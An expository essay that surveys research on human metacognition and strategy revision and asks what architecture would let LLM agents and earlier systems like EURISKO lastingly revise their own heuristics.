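# Metacognition and self-monitoring: can a system revise its own heuristics, and can current LLMs?

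## What is metacognition, and what counts as revising a heuristic?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. People do it when they reread a paragraph because it didn't sink in, or write down a phone number because they don't trust their memory. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly through experiments on memory and learning. More recently, AI researchers have applied the term to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly in the hope that a model able to spot its own weaknesses could also fix them. But fixing a wrong answer is much easier than changing the habit that produced it, and a system can fix many of its answers without changing any of its habits.

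### Knowing about one's own thinking

Experiments on metacognition predate the term. In 1965 Josef Hart showed that people who fail to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question can still judge with some accuracy whether they will recognize it later. The child psychologist John Flavell coined "metamemory" and "metacognition" in the following decade, by analogy with "metalanguage" (Proust, 2025, *Metacognition*).

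Flavell's account starts from *metacognitive knowledge*, which is what a person believes about themselves as a thinker ("I forget names"), about tasks ("essay exams are harder than multiple choice") and about strategies ("testing myself works better than rereading"). It also includes *metacognitive experiences*, the feelings that come up during the work, such as the sense that a passage is too hard. Psychologists now use the term *metacognitive regulation* for planning an approach, keeping track of it and judging afterwards how well it went.

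These parts affect one another. A feeling of difficulty calls up relevant knowledge, the person uses it to pick a strategy, and the result brings new feelings, which can add to what the person knows or revise it. Oh and Gobet (2025) wrote this cycle out as an algorithm in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* and found a gap. Flavell allowed that experience changes what people know about their strategies, but he did not specify where the record of past attempts is kept or how a failure lowers the person's estimate of the strategy that failed. Self-revision depends on both, so a programmer would have to supply them.

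Psychologists also disagree about how much self-understanding metacognition takes. Flavell and Henry Wellman thought of it as a form of social cognition, which would rule it out for children too young to attribute thoughts to anyone. On the rival view, it is a feedback loop that compares the present state with the goal, acts on the difference, and compares again. Proust lists a good deal of evidence for the loop view. Twenty-month-olds selectively turn to a caregiver for help when they can't remember where a toy is, well before they talk about minds. Monkeys and dolphins also monitor their own memory and perception. Critics objected that the animals might only have learned which responses earned a reward, and the early experiments did reward them trial by trial. Later designs addressed much of this objection, though some philosophers still think metacognition requires explicit judgments about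 one's own mind. If the loop view is right, a creature can have metacognition without being able to describe it, and presumably a fluent description of one's own thinking doesn't prove that the speaker has such a loop.

### Two levels, joined in both directions

In *Metamemory* (1990), the psychologists Nelson and Narens gave the loop view its standard form. They split thinking into an object level, which does the task (reading, recalling, adding up), and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of how the object level is doing. In *monitoring*, information flows up from the object level to the meta-level. In *control*, information flows back down and changes what the object level does. They compare the two flows to a telephone handset, with one end for listening and the other for speaking.

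Monitoring and control are each useless without the other. Control alone gives a system no information about whether its instructions worked. Nelson and Narens also described the opposite defect, a "spylike" mechanism that has information about a system but cannot affect it. The relation between the levels is also asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta-level, so two department chairs discussing each other's departments would not qualify.

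Under their definition, control can either change the state of a process, by starting, continuing or stopping it, or change the process itself. Nearly all of their examples are of the first kind, but a system that revises its own heuristics is doing the second.

Nelson and Narens studied introspection as one might study a telescope, to find out where it distorts, rather than assuming it was accurate. The distortions can be large. In a 1976 experiment, people saw a list of number–word pairs once and then ranked the pairs by how likely they were to recognize them later. Their rankings were very consistent but had almost no predictive value. The researchers at first described this as a consistent distortion in self-knowledge, but eventually concluded that the pairs had never settled into long-term memory firmly enough to be monitored. Inaccurate self-monitoring still matters because people act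 on it.

### A student the night before an exam

Nelson and Narens illustrate their model with a college student preparing for a test. Suppose she has sixty anatomy terms to learn in one evening. Before opening the book, she decides how well she needs to know each term tonight, allowing for what she will forget by morning. Nelson and Narens call this her "norm of study". She then looks through the list, guesses which terms will be hard, and plans to spend longer on those. People do behave like this in experiments, although the link between expected difficulty and time spent is far from perfect.

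When she starts studying, she covers the definition of "tibia", recites it, and predicts that she will still remember it tomorrow, which is a *judgment of learning*. She can't recall the definition of "brachial plexus" but senses that she would recognize it, which is a *feeling of knowing*. In both cases she compares her current grasp of the term with the norm of study. If it falls short, she studies the term for longer and compares again. Otherwise she moves on.

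The loop works well only if the monitoring is accurate. If she tests herself seconds after reading, the answer is still in short-term memory, so recalling it is a poor predictor of whether she will remember it tomorrow. Nelson and Narens mention preliminary results suggesting that a short delay before judging makes the judgment more accurate. Fluency can also mislead. Proust notes that a feeling of fluency often goes with being right, but that people reasoning in a hurry take the fluency of their own responses as a sign of correctness when it isn't one. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, students who were told to keep studying each item until they were sure of getting everything right recalled only 49% on the test. They had only one session with each item, and Nelson and Narens caution that repeated study might give different results, since people do learn things to mastery.

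It is also debatable whether she should spend most of her time on the terms furthest from the norm. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) call this rule discrepancy reduction and trace it to Nelson and Narens, among others. They argue that the rule can't account for more recent data, and propose instead that learners study material just beyond what they already know, which they call the "region of proximal learning".

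After an hour of rereading, the student still hasn't learned the nerves of the arm, so she switches to drawing the arm from memory and labelling it. In the model, she has consulted a library of strategies, each with an estimate of how fast it works for each kind of item. A teaching guide, ASCB's *Definitions, Underpinnings, and Benefits*, separates mnemonic tools, which help students remember, from metacognitive tools, which help them monitor or control their learning. Her drawing is both, because labelling it helps her remember the nerves and the gaps show her what she doesn't know.

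She does plenty of monitoring and control that evening, but she has not yet revised a heuristic, or at least not obviously, because drawing was already one of her methods. If a bad mark leads her to lower her estimate of how well rereading works, she has made a lasting change to her rule for choosing between methods. If she starts leaving ten minutes between reading and drawing, and keeps doing so, she has changed the method itself. How people come to make such changes is a separate research topic.

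### Four kinds of change

A *heuristic* is a reusable procedure that gives good enough answers with little effort. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called this idea satisficing, and Nelson and Narens quote him on memory search, where "retrieval ends when a good-enough alternative is found". Some heuristics are explicit rules that a person could write down. Others are implicit, like the student's habit of mistaking ease for knowledge, and a person may follow one for years without noticing.

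Suppose a market trader estimates totals by rounding each number to the nearest ten before multiplying. For 14 crates at 14 euros each, she gets 10 × 10 = 100 euros, but the correct total is 196.

She discovers the mistake and writes 196 on the bill. This is *correction*. Her habit hasn't changed, so when the next customer wants 13 crates at 14 euros, she will again say 100 instead of 182.

She also knows long multiplication. If she senses that rounding is risky for this sum and works it out on paper, she has made a *selection* from the procedures she already had. Good selection can be worth a lot of money to her, but it doesn't change either procedure.

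Now suppose she adopts a new rule of rounding the larger number up when both would round down. For 14 × 14 she now gets 10 × 20 = 200. For 23 × 24 she gets 20 × 30 = 600, where the old rule gave 400 and the correct answer is 552. This is *revision*, a lasting change to the heuristic that also applies to problems she hasn't seen yet. A revision needn't be an improvement. For 11 × 12, which is 132, the old rule gave 100 and the new one gives 200, which is further off.

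Her way of making revisions let that bad case through. She patched the rule until it handled the sum she had got wrong, then kept it. Suppose she now tries every new rule on a page of old sums and keeps it only if the total error falls. If 11 × 12 had been on the page, she might have limited the trick to numbers ending in 3 or 4. She has then revised her *improvement procedure*, the process by which she proposes, tests and keeps revisions. No estimate changes today, but every later revision has to pass the new test, whether it concerns rounding or anything else she adjusts in the same way.

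A rule for choosing between procedures is itself a heuristic, so changing that rule counts as revision. The trader is only selecting a method when she decides once to use long multiplication. If she decides to use it for all numbers ending in 3 or 4, and sticks to that, she has revised her selection rule without changing either method of multiplying. She could go on to revise how she picks sums for the test page, and there is no natural highest level of revision.

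### How an LLM runs

An LLM is a very large mathematical function, and numbers called *weights* determine its behaviour. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model predicts text well. Further rounds of training, known as finetuning, adjust them again, for instance so that the model follows instructions. In use, the model takes in a stretch of text, its *context*, and produces a single token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software appends the token to the context and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

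The weights normally stay fixed throughout. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMs as memory-less functions, because nothing carries over from one call to the next unless someone puts it in the new prompt. A chatbot appears to remember the last message because the software around it feeds the conversation back in. The context can still change a model's behavior considerably. A few worked examples in the prompt are often enough to get it to perform a new task, an effect known as in-context learning, which lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt.

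For longer jobs, developers wrap the model in a *scaffold*, ordinary code that builds prompts, runs tools, stores notes and calls the model repeatedly until the job is done. Van Duijn and colleagues call this a harness. The model and scaffold together make an *agent*.

A heuristic could be in any of these places. Many are in the weights, where nobody wrote them. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work by Nikankin and colleagues, who found that LLMs do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small patterns that each cover a narrow range of cases, instead of a general algorithm. Other heuristics are sentences in a prompt ("check the units before answering") or lines of code in the scaffold.

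Suppose a model gets a long multiplication wrong, the user objects, and the model then produces the right number. This is correction, and a new conversation will start from the same weights that produced the error. If the model instead sends the multiplication to a calculator program, that is selection. Revision requires a change that outlasts the task, such as new weights or an instruction that the scaffold saves and loads the next time. The improvement procedure is whatever determines which new weights or saved instructions to keep, and it is often code that people wrote in advance.

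A promise made during a conversation is an awkward case. A model may write that it will check every sum from now on, and having that sentence in its context may lead it to check more for the rest of the conversation, which improves its work on later tasks there. This is a temporary revision, and any claim about it should include how long it lasted.

### What AI papers mean by the word

AI papers seldom draw these lines. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the field and found no clear or agreed definition of metacognition for language models. They report that the word often describes a model reflecting on its output and trying again, which fits the psychological concept only loosely. The formal definitions they collected also disagree. One group of researchers defines metacognition as evaluating one's competence from internal representations. Another defines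 "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. A third definition, of "meta-reflection", is much more demanding. It requires a system to maintain its performance by changing strategy when the task's constraints change, in a case where keeping the old strategy would have hurt performance, and to show observable signs of the switch. A model could easily meet one of these definitions and fail the others. Liu and colleagues take a broad view to cover the whole field, which is reasonable for a survey, but they also warn against confusing metacognition with simple reflection.

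Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) also call the term "metacognition" unstable in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*. They found it applied to prompting styles, stated confidence, planning document searches, tool use and agents' memories.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) defines reflection as a form of metacognition that includes "adjusting future behavior", but its experiments don't match that definition. They give models reasoning that contains errors and count a correct final answer as implicit reflection, even when the model never mentions the errors. In some tests, the faulty reasoning comes from another source. Getting the right answer despite someone else's mistake is useful, but it doesn't involve monitoring one's own thinking in Nelson and Narens's sense, and it need not carry over to future behaviour.

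In a common design called a retry loop, the model generates an answer, checks it and tries again. Oh and Gobet object that such loops leave out the steps before the first attempt, which include judging the difficulty, choosing a method and deciding how good the answer needs to be. Their argument is about design, and they offer no experiments of their own to show that adding these steps would help. When a scaffold calls a model once to write an answer and again to criticize it, van Duijn and colleagues consider it debatable whether the model or the scaffold is reflecting.

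Nelson and Narens's spy example may also apply to LLM agents. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) describes these agents as a case of monitoring without control, because models may contain signals about their own reliability but not use them when choosing what to do. If this is right, better confidence estimates alone won't produce a system that manages its own thinking.

Some authors have started to apply stricter criteria. Ji and colleagues separate self-control, which changes the output in progress, from self-adaptation, which carries the consequences into later behaviour. This distinction is close to the one between correction and revision. For each finding, Van Duijn and colleagues ask what exactly the system monitors, how we know, and whether the result then controls anything. To judge a claim that a system has revised a heuristic, we would also want to know what is different when the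 next task begins and where that difference is stored.

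## How do people change the heuristics they use?

Most of what psychologists know about how people change their heuristics comes from experiments in which people repeat the same kind of task dozens of times while researchers record their methods. Over those trials, people may get better at choosing among methods they already have, or they may acquire a new one. The first kind of change is easier to study, and psychologists have a fairly precise theory of it.

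### Payoff minus cost

One might suppose that people weigh up the costs and benefits of each method before they start. But a full analysis usually takes longer than simply using the most accurate method, and someone who reasons about how to reason may next have to reason about that. *Rational metareasoning*, an approach from AI research, offers a way out. Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, turned it into a theory of human thinking. On their account, people learn from experience to predict how each strategy will do on a problem, going by features they can see at a glance, such as the length of a list or the amount of money at stake. They then use the strategy with the highest expected payoff minus cost, a quantity called the value of computation (VOC):

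VOC(s, p) = E[U | s, p] − λ · E[T | s, p]

Here s is the strategy and p is the problem. U is the payoff from the strategy's answer, T is the time the strategy takes, and λ is what a unit of time is worth to the person. E[…] is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes.

The market trader can either round her numbers or do long multiplication. Suppose rounding gives a good enough total 70% of the time and takes 1 unit of effort, while long multiplication does so 95% of the time and takes 3. If a good total is worth 10 to her on the same scale, rounding has a value of 0.70 × 10 − 1 = 6 and long multiplication 0.95 × 10 − 3 = 6.5, so she should do long multiplication. If a good total is worth only 5, rounding has a value of 2.5 and long multiplication 1.75, so she should round. The two methods have equal value when a good total is worth 8. Using a sloppy heuristic may therefore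 be sensible, at least when little depends on the answer.

The trader doesn't know these numbers in advance. In the model, she updates her predictions of a strategy's payoff and running time whenever she uses it, and estimates the value of her time from how fast she has been earning. She also needs to try strategies she is unsure about, or she might never find out that one of them is better. So the model draws a random guess at each strategy's value, from the range consistent with her experience, and picks the strategy with the highest guess. A strategy she has barely tried has a wide range, so its guess is sometimes the highest. Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, found that an earlier version of the model also beat existing methods at choosing sorting algorithms for a computer.

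### Do people really choose this way?

Two simpler rival theories, SSL and RELACS, assume that people learn which strategy works best on average in a given environment and then favour it for every problem there. Another rival theory, SCADS, links strategies to types of problem.

To test these theories against each other, Lieder and Griffiths taught 100 online participants two ways of sorting a list of numbers. Cocktail sort is quick on short or nearly sorted lists, while merge sort is better for long lists in nearly reverse order. After 11 practice lists, participants chose a method for each of 18 new ones, knowing that they would have to carry out one of their choices. They picked merge sort for 82% of the long reversed lists, but for only 30% of the long, nearly sorted lists and 27% of the short ones. 83% of participants chose merge sort more often when it was the better method than when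 it was the worse one. The metareasoning model did so in 70.5% of simulations. The best rival, a version of SCADS with problem categories tuned to the experiment, did so in 59%. SSL and RELACS failed because cocktail sort had been faster on most of the practice lists, and they had no way to learn that the new lists required a different method.

People also learn how much to think. In a second experiment, 100 participants chose between gambles under time pressure, in a setting where examining the odds wasted time. The share of problems in which they looked at any payoff fell from 37% to 19%, and they earned more points per second. Because they may just have been getting bored, Lieder and Griffiths ran a third experiment, with 144 participants after exclusions, in which small gambles started out as a distraction and then became the only way to win anything. People responded by thinking more.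 They engaged with 59% of the small gambles by the end, up from 49%, and looked at more information before choosing. But they looked at less information on hopeless gambles, where every outcome was a loss, and boredom wouldn't produce that combination.

The simpler theories do fit some data better. Lieder and Griffiths reanalysed an earlier experiment by Rieskamp and Otto, in which people made 168 investment choices. For one group, the right approach was always *take-the-best*, which means choosing by the most reliable indicator that separates the options and ignoring the rest. For the other group, weighing all the indicators was always better. SSL fitted these data with less than half the error of the metareasoning model. This is unsurprising, since people have little to gain from examining each problem if the same strategy is always right.

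In their fourth experiment, Lieder and Griffiths mixed the two kinds of problem. 100 participants each played a banker and decided 100 times which of two companies should get a loan. Take-the-best and weighing everything always gave opposite answers, and each was right on half the problems, so anyone who stuck with one of them would score 50%. People's choices matched the appropriate strategy 76% of the time, rising from 70% in the first ten trials to 80% in the last ten. The simulated learners that look for one best strategy stayed at chance. However, people already did well on the first trial, so they must have brought some of this skill with them. Lieder and Griffiths also concede that participants may have had a single strategy, outside the model, that copes with both kinds of problem, so this experiment alone can't prove that they were switching.

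The four experiments are good evidence that people revise their rules for choosing between strategies, at least within a session. But the strategies themselves stay the same. When Lieder and Griffiths simulated children learning to add, they had to insert two new counting methods by hand, after 90 and 95 problems, to roughly match when real children had discovered them. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't yet cover how people discover strategies or change existing ones.

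### Making planning visible

Studying new strategies is harder because nobody can see a person think. People's own explanations are unreliable, and many different ways of thinking can lead to the same decision. The *Mouselab-MDP* task partly addresses these problems by using mouse clicks to represent thoughts. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of choices.) Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) describe the usual version in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people's planning strategies*. A participant steers a spider through a web, collecting the gain or loss at each spot it visits. The amounts start out hidden, but before moving, the participant can click on any spot to reveal its amount for a $1 fee in game money. Each click stands for one step of planning, such as imagining what it would be like to end up there, and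 the fee stands for the effort.

In a common setup, the route has three steps. The first step can gain or lose at most $4, the second $8 and the third $48. The best strategy is to look at the far ends of the web first and start moving as soon as a click reveals +$48. At first, many people look only at the next step or don't look at all.

Jain and colleagues use a person's sequence of clicks on each trial to infer which of 79 planning strategies they were most likely using. On simulated data, the method recovered the right strategy 80% of the time. Among real participants, checking the far ends and stopping at a high value gradually became the most common type of strategy. The change was more abrupt within individuals, as a statistical model in which people repeat a strategy for a while and then jump to another fitted better than one in which they drift between similar strategies. The sequence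 of strategies was also unique for most participants (86%).

### What feedback on planning adds

If people learn to plan by trial and error, telling them which planning steps were errors should help. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, built a tutor to do this. They computed the best strategy for the web task. During practice, the tutor responded to each poor click with a delay, longer for worse clicks, and highlighted the spots the participant should have clicked instead. A second group got feedback only on where they moved the spider, and a third got none. All three groups then took the same test without help.

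On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is optimal, the group with feedback on planning averaged 94.4, compared with 77.0 for the group with no feedback. Feedback on moves didn't help (73.5). The whole advantage came from looking at the far ends first, which people trained by the tutor did on 98% of test trials, compared with 66% in the no-feedback group. Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern when they analyzed each strategy people used in an experiment of this kind. People used the near-optimal strategy on 58% of trials after feedback on planning and on 31% without it.

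The habit also carried over to other problems. On a harder flight-planning task with five steps, a new cover story and costlier information, Callaway and colleagues found that the tutored group scored 74.6 and the others about 57. In another experiment, the tutored group did the flight task a day after training and still did well, scoring 81.2. This meets the definition of revision better than anything in the strategy-selection experiments, because the participants changed how they planned, kept the change overnight and used it on a task they hadn't practised. But the tutor already knew the best strategy and graded every click against it, so most of the improvement procedure was outside the learner. The no-feedback group better shows what people do on their own, and about a third of the time they still weren't looking at the far ends first.

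### Discovering a strategy nobody supplied

Jain and colleagues' method treats every change as a switch among 79 fixed strategies, so it can't distinguish inventing a way of planning from remembering one. *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies* (He & Lieder, 2024) therefore used a web whose best strategy was so odd that no one was likely to know it beforehand.

In their web, exactly one branch begins with a gain, and it ends in two far spots, one worth +50 and the other −50. Clicks cost 1 for the nearest spots, 3 for the middle ones and 30 for the far ones. The best strategy is to find that branch with cheap clicks and then spend 30 to reveal just one of its far spots, since that also shows what the other is worth. Choosing between the two blindly would yield 0 on average, whereas the expensive click guarantees 50, a net gain of 20.

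He and Lieder gave 349 people 120 rounds of this task. Only 0.79% used the best strategy in the first round, compared with 28.57% in the last. So people can discover a planning strategy from experience alone, although most were still not using the best one by the end.

To explain how, He and Lieder use *metacognitive reinforcement learning*. Reinforcement learning is trial-and-error learning in which actions that lead to rewards become more likely. In the metacognitive version, the actions are steps of thinking. The model describes each possible click by up to 63 features, such as how far along the route it looks, how uncertain the amount is and how often the person has clicked there before. A weight on each feature makes clicks with that feature more or less attractive. After each round, the model adjusts the weights:

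w ← w + α · Σₜ γ^(t−1) · r(bₜ, cₜ) · ∇ ln π(cₜ | bₜ)

Here w is the list of weights. At step t, the person knows bₜ and performs cₜ, which is either a click or the decision to stop planning, and r is the reward for cₜ after fees. The probability of choosing that step under the current weights is π, and ∇ ln π is the direction in which to move the weights to make the step more likely. Multiplying by r makes steps with a positive reward more likely and steps with a negative reward less likely. The learning rate α sets how far the weights move, and γ can make later steps in a round count for less.

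In this model the weights are the strategy, so practice can revise it into a way of planning that nobody wrote down. Lieder and Griffiths's model instead describes how people select a strategy from a list.

He and Lieder found that this kind of learning best explained 61% of participants. A model of pure habit, in which people repeat planning steps they have often performed before, whatever the result, best explained 39%. Selection from the 79 ready-made strategies explained less than 1%, but it was at some disadvantage because the list only approximated the best strategy. Of the 121 people that the habit model fitted best, 21 probably weren't acting out of habit. They had looked at every spot early on, worked out the structure of the web and then adopted the optimal strategy almost at once. The learning models improve only gradually, so someone who has one big insight and then stops changing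 can be misclassified as habitual.

This may be part of why the models, when fitted to people's clicks, discover the strategy more slowly than people do. A follow-up, *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery* (He and Lieder, 2025), added some plausible mechanisms to the models: an internal reward for learning something useful, a personal liking or dislike for effort, and an explicit estimate of what one would earn by stopping now. A version with at least one of these additions fitted about 70% of participants better than the plain model did, but none of the versions discovered the strategy as quickly as people did. Participants who seemed to make the explicit estimate averaged 0.43 clicks per round, against 1.70 for everyone else, and scored lower, so thinking more deliberately about one's own thinking apparently doesn't guarantee better planning.

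It is also unclear whether a brain could run anything like these models, since they depend on features that researchers chose by hand. Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, trained an artificial neural network that carries information from one step to the next in its activity. It could either act or take a small penalty to get more information, such as another noisy estimate of how good a snack is. The network learned to examine options in much the same pattern as people do, and its internal activity resembled recordings from the brains of macaques making similar choices. It acquired this way of thinking slowly, through changes in its weights, and then applied it quickly to new choices after the researchers froze those weights. Chen and colleagues still had to decide which mental operations the network could choose from.

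### Children inventing arithmetic shortcuts

Children invent new strategies often enough for psychologists to observe them doing it. *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006) describes an experiment in which Siegler and Stern gave German second graders problems like 18 + 5 − 5. An adult sees at once that the fives cancel, but most of the children at first added and then subtracted, which took them about 12 seconds.

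Siegler and Stern followed 31 children who didn't yet use the shortcut, for one session a week over eight weeks. On every problem they timed the child, watched for signs of counting and asked how the child had found the answer. Sometimes a child answered within four seconds, too fast to have done the sum, but claimed to have added and subtracted all the numbers. Siegler calls this the unconscious shortcut, and almost 90% of the children used it before they first reported using the shortcut. Among children who practised only on problems the shortcut solves, unconscious use accounted for 80% of the last three trials before they first described the shortcut correctly. Solution times dropped abruptly, from 12 seconds to under 3, when children switched to the shortcut.

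Some of these children may have known what they were doing and said they had done the sum because school rewards that. The response times can't rule this out. But if Siegler is right, the children changed their strategy first and became aware of the change later.

Children also applied the new strategy too broadly. Those who had practised only on cancelling problems were more likely to use it both on new problems where it worked, such as 18 − 5 + 5, and on problems where it didn't, such as 18 + 5 + 5.

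Shrager and Siegler's SCADS, described above as a theory of how children choose strategies, also includes a simple mechanism for discovering new ones. It keeps a record of the steps it took on the last problem. When the current strategy has become automatic enough to free up attention, SCADS applies two rules to that record. It deletes redundant steps, and if a strategy works better when done in a certain order, it makes a version that always uses that order. To add 3 and 5, a beginner might count out three fingers, then five, and then all eight. Cutting the redundant counting and starting with the larger number gives "5, 6, 7, 8". Before trying a new strategy, SCADS uses a filter to reject any that doesn't include both numbers, such as counting the first number twice.

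This is a small improvement procedure, with one step that proposes changes and another that tests them. Shrager and Siegler supplied both steps, so the program can revise how it adds but not how it comes up with revisions. The testing step has some basis in how children behave. Over 30 sessions in an earlier study by Siegler and Jenkins, preschoolers invented several valid ways of adding and no invalid ones.

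Children find new strategies while succeeding at a task as well as while failing. Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports this finding from Siegler's summary of about 50 studies that tracked children's learning closely as it happened. A system that revised its heuristics only after detecting an error would miss some of the improvements that children make.

### How well do people know what they are doing?

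People change only some of their heuristics, often slowly, and they can do it without an accurate picture of their own minds. This is the human standard against which LLMs can be compared.

People judge their strategies by unreliable cues. A student who mistakes ease of reading for knowledge will overestimate the benefit of rereading, so she will keep rereading if she picks the strategy whose expected benefit most exceeds the time and effort it takes. Practice can make this worse. In the memory model that Lieder and Griffiths borrowed for their simulation of children's addition, a child gives a remembered answer if its link to the problem is strong enough to pass a confidence threshold. Producing an answer strengthens its link by 0.06 if the answer is right and by 0.03 if it is wrong, so a child who keeps giving the same wrong answer to 4 + 3 could become quite sure of it. These numbers are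 assumptions, not measurements, but they illustrate how repetition can raise confidence even in a wrong answer.

People also misreport why they do things. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's classic 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describes one of their studies, in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. When asked for their reasons, none of them mentioned its position. Siegler's second graders gave wrong accounts of their own arithmetic, and his later simulation suggests that people can report a strategy only after using it enough times, with very fast strategies requiring more uses. Most of these children could not have correctly described their new strategy when they discovered it, so it would be odd to require a machine to describe its heuristics correctly before crediting it with revising them.

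Finally, people keep using old strategies after they have stopped being worthwhile. In one of the webs that Jain and colleagues studied, not planning at all was the worst-scoring strategy, yet people still used it on 12.5% of trials after 30 rounds of practice, though some may just have wanted to finish. The second graders are a clearer case. Once they had found the shortcut, they used it consistently for the rest of that session. A week later, fewer than 35% used it on any of the first four problems, and the others had gone back to working out the sum. By the last problem of that session, more than 90% were using the shortcut again.

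## What kind of architecture lets a system rewrite its own heuristics?

People revise their heuristics with brains that nobody designed for the purpose, but an engineer who wants a machine to do the same has to decide which parts to build. Breaking the job down helps with that decision.

### Five requirements

Take the market trader again, whose rounding makes her undercharge. She will end up with a better rule only if five things are in place:

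1. *A signal.* She has to find out that a total was wrong. If no one points it out and she never checks her takings, she will go on undercharging.
2. *A trace.* She has to connect the error to her rounding, and not to a miscounted crate.
3. *Write access.* She has to be able to change the rule. An assistant using a till that rounds automatically might understand the problem perfectly and still be stuck with it.
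4. *A test.* She needs some way to check that the new rule beats the old one, and not only on the sum that went wrong.
5. *Retention.* The new rule has to last until the next market day, and it mustn't spoil the other things she does with numbers.

The signal needn't be an error. A method that works but takes too long can also prompt a revision.

Accurate error detection is not worth much unless the system can also make good corrections. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) cites a theorem about programs that attach several labels to an item, which shows that even a very accurate error detector may not lead to corrections that improve the program's overall accuracy. The paper also describes a system that turns text into equations. Its error alarms were right only 48.8% of the time, but it still reached 87.7% accuracy because an alarm only sent the problem to a more powerful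 model for another look.

A *modular architecture*, made of separable parts that an engineer can identify, test and change with little effect on the others, helps with all five requirements. Because each part has a narrow job, errors can show up where they arise instead of only in the final answer. A log of which parts ran narrows down the possible sources of an error. Small parts are easier to edit than large ones, and an engineer can test an edit by replacing the old version of a part with the new one and holding everything else constant. The unchanged parts should keep working as before. All this assumes that the parts are separate, but parts that look separate on a diagram can still depend on each other in practice.

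### Where a revision is stored

To say whether an AI agent has revised anything, it helps to have names for the places where a change could be. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, write an agent at time t as

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ), with Σₜ = (pₜ, mₜ, 𝒯ₜ, gₜ)

Here θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold around it. The scaffold consists of the prompts p, the memory m and its rules for storing and retrieving, the tools 𝒯, and any other control code g. During a task, the agent also has a temporary state X, such as the current conversation or a half-finished plan. θ, Σ and X all affect what the agent does next, but X normally disappears when the task ends.

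Self-improvement is then an update to θ or Σ that outlasts the task:

Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁:ₜ, E(π; Σₜ, Cₜ))

E stands for running the agent, with its current behaviour π, on a set of tasks C to produce material to learn from, such as results, criticisms or proposed edits. U is the rule that turns this material into a lasting change. U also takes the agent's earlier versions, A₁:ₜ, as input, so it can undo a change that turned out badly. Together, E and U make up the improvement procedure.

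Suppose an LLM agent writes bills for the trader and gets a long multiplication wrong. If it writes "use the calculator" in the conversation, only X has changed, and the agent starts the next day without that sentence. If the scaffold adds the sentence to the agent's standing instructions, p has changed. If a training run on its past bills makes the model use the calculator without being told to, θ has changed. Ren and colleagues note that weight updates are slower and more expensive and affect the model's behaviour globally, whereas scaffold updates are usually faster, easier to reverse and more dependent on context.

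However, a lasting change doesn't always revise a heuristic. If the agent saves a customer's address, m changes but the agent's way of working doesn't. Fan and Lan (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, which grades how fully modern agents implement older ideas about cognition. They reserve their top grade for systems in which experience changes how the agent later selects or triggers its actions, so storing text alone doesn't qualify. Revision therefore requires an update to θ or Σ, but one also has to check that the agent now handles new tasks differently.

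### EURISKO: heuristics that edit heuristics

In the late 1970s, Douglas Lenat set out to write a program that could rewrite any of its own heuristics. His previous program, AM, had discovered mathematical concepts by making small changes to pieces of Lisp code, but it eventually stalled. Lenat thought this was because it couldn't find new heuristics for the areas it opened up. AM's successor, *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983), treated heuristics as one more subject to explore.

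EURISKO stores each heuristic as a record with named slots. Some slots specify when the heuristic applies and what it does. Others list its author, track record and "worth", a number from 0 to 1000. Mathematical concepts and spaceship designs have the same format, so a heuristic that can edit them can also edit other heuristics.

Lenat describes how EURISKO tried to generalize one of its heuristics, H12. H12 had succeeded many times, which triggered another heuristic that recommends generalizing whatever often works. EURISKO copied H12 and replaced an AND with an OR in the slot that gives a quick first check of whether the heuristic is relevant. The copy passed this check much more often, but it was relevant no more often than before, and the check wasn't noticeably faster. EURISKO deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never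 to replace AND with OR in a condition, another was never to generalize that slot, and a third was never to change the main connective in any slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

This episode meets all five requirements. EURISKO revised part of its own improvement procedure as well as a heuristic, because the surviving rules govern how it makes later revisions. It did this some forty years before LLM agents began to edit their own code.

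It took Lenat years to get this far. In early versions, a heuristic had one IF slot and one THEN slot, and many of these contained over a page of code. The program could edit them freely, but the results were almost always useless or worse. Lenat gradually spread the code over dozens of specialized slots, such as one for what a heuristic prints at the end. As the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, a high percentage of the edits began to produce valid heuristics. In a slot with a known purpose and format, a small change usually yields something meaningful. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, draws the same lesson from EURISKO, that the form of a program's representations must be closely tied to their meaning. Lenat changed many things over those years, so this wasn't a controlled experiment, but it is good evidence that letting a program edit its own heuristics is of little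 use unless their code is divided into pieces of the right size.

EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game called Traveller, in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated battles, compared the winning and losing fleets, and proposed design rules that would have favoured the winner. It checked these against recorded battles and, if more than one survived, ran new battles to decide between them. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organizers then changed the rules, which made many of its designs illegal or useless. Most of its general heuristics still held, such as choosing a nearly extreme solution, and EURISKO won again in 1982.

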